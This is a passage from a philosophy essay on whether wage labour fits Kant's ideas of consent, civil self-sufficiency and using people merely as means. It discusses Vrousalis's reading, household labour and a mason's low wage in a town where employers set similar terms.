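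The essay's own point about the worker's consent is a better answer to the charge that employers necessarily treat workers like equipment. By making a labour contract, the employer acknowledges the worker's "independent personality", whereas no one needs a machine's consent to use it.

However, consent on the first day may not cover what happens afterwards. A mason who agrees to build a wall for a fixed price knows what he will have to do and can decide for himself whether to start at the left or the right. An employee agrees to follow instructions that his employer has not yet given. For forty hours a week, he gives up part of his power to set his own ends. His employer may send him to build a wall on Monday and a chimney on Tuesday, and tell him when he can eat lunch.

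Signing away some of this power cannot be wrong in itself, because every promise does it. Kant's requirement that the work be definite in kind and amount rules out an employer who can demand anything, but not one who chooses among ordinary building jobs within fixed hours. An employee can also usually give notice, and so decide for himself whether the arrangement continues. How much this protects him depends on whether he can afford to leave.

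### Dependence on an employer

Kant knew that people who work for others depend on them, and he concluded that many of them should not vote. He held that a full citizen must have *civil self-sufficiency* as well as freedom and equality before the law. He described self-sufficiency as owing one's existence to one's own rights and powers and not to another person's choice (6:314). People without it are passive citizens and may not vote. His examples include women, domestic servants, a woodcutter hired to work in someone's yard, a private tutor, and a blacksmith in India who takes his tools into other people's houses. A European blacksmith who makes goods and sells them to the public is an active citizen. Kant also counts a barber as passive but a wigmaker as active, even if the customer supplies the hair.

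Nicholas Vrousalis uses these examples in *Kant on Citizenship and Poverty*. His central claim, according to the Erasmus School of Philosophy's *From Kant to Contemporary Justice* (2026), is that self-sufficiency is "interdependent independence". Citizens rely on one another's work, but each can use his own powers without asking another private person's permission. Vrousalis compares them to musicians in an orchestra. A violinist needs the other players, but she is not independent if somebody outside the orchestra owns her violin and can take it away at will. The Indian blacksmith is in a similar position if he can use his skill only when the owners of iron let him. Vrousalis concludes that Kant could not justify wage labour as a social position, and that a just society would give everybody the independence that Kant reserved for a few.

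*Kant on civil self-sufficiency* offers a rival reading, on which people lack self-sufficiency when they are under a private individual's authority for their survival, and economic relations alone do not determine whether they are self-sufficient. The two readings differ about why the tutor may not vote, but on both, an employee's dependence on his employer is a political concern.

Vrousalis's conclusion about justice is attractive, but Kant did not draw it. Kant lists the hire of labour among ordinary contracts, and he responds to the woodcutter's dependence by denying him the vote, not by criticising the man who hired him. He also seems to think it enough that anyone *can* work his way up to active citizenship, though this possibility does little for a woodcutter who never does. Kant's treatment of the woodcutter shows that, in his view, a person may lack independence even if nobody has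 used him merely as a means.

Someone can also be exploited without being dependent in Kant's sense. A mason who quotes a price for a finished wall is much like the wigmaker, so by Kant's standard he is his own master. Yet he has to take 2,450 because of his rent. A private tutor to a rich family, by contrast, may have savings, a good salary and three other offers, and Kant would still call him dependent. Turning all employees into independent producers would free them from their employers' instructions, but it would not protect them from a customer who knew they were short of money.

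Pascoe argues that Kant's account of independence depends on his theory of labour, and that this theory also covers the work that sustains a household, such as cooking and looking after children. The independent blacksmith can spend all day at his forge because somebody else makes his dinner and minds his sons. If that person is his wife or his maid, Kant classes her as a passive citizen. A society of independent producers could therefore still depend on people who had no independence, unless it changed who did the housework and on what terms.

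### Single agreements and the conditions behind them

Suppose ten firms in a town hire masons, and all offer the same low wage. A mason without savings can refuse any one of them, but not all ten. Each employer can truthfully say that the mason was free to turn her down and that she would have respected his decision. The defender of the labour contract is right that the mason was free to refuse each agreement, and the socialist is right that he had no real choice about working for somebody on roughly those terms. They disagree because the defender asks whether an employer wrongs the mason by making the contract, while the socialist asks whether he should have to accept such a contract.

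The formula of humanity seems better suited to the first question. It begins "So act", and a person can obey or disobey it, whereas a low wage level or a shortage of jobs is not anyone's action. Perhaps none of the ten employers intended it. If each of them used the mason merely as a means because of what the other nine were doing, an employer could violate an absolute prohibition without changing her conduct, just because her competitors cut their wages.

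But Kant treats the second question as a moral one too. He allows the state to tax the wealthy to support people who cannot support themselves (6:326). In an essay of 1793, he asks how so many people who could have acquired lasting possessions came to serve a landowner in order to live (8:296). He also remarks that the rich can usually afford to be generous because unjust government has favoured them and left others in need of their help, and he wonders whether their generosity then counts as beneficence (6:454).

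If the mason is short of money because he broke his leg in the spring, the owner who pays him 2,450 takes advantage of bad luck. But suppose the mason is short of money because his rent is high, and it is high because the owner, who sits on the town council, voted to keep cheap lodgings out of the district. The owner then profits from a need he helped create, and paying the other 550 would hardly be a gift.
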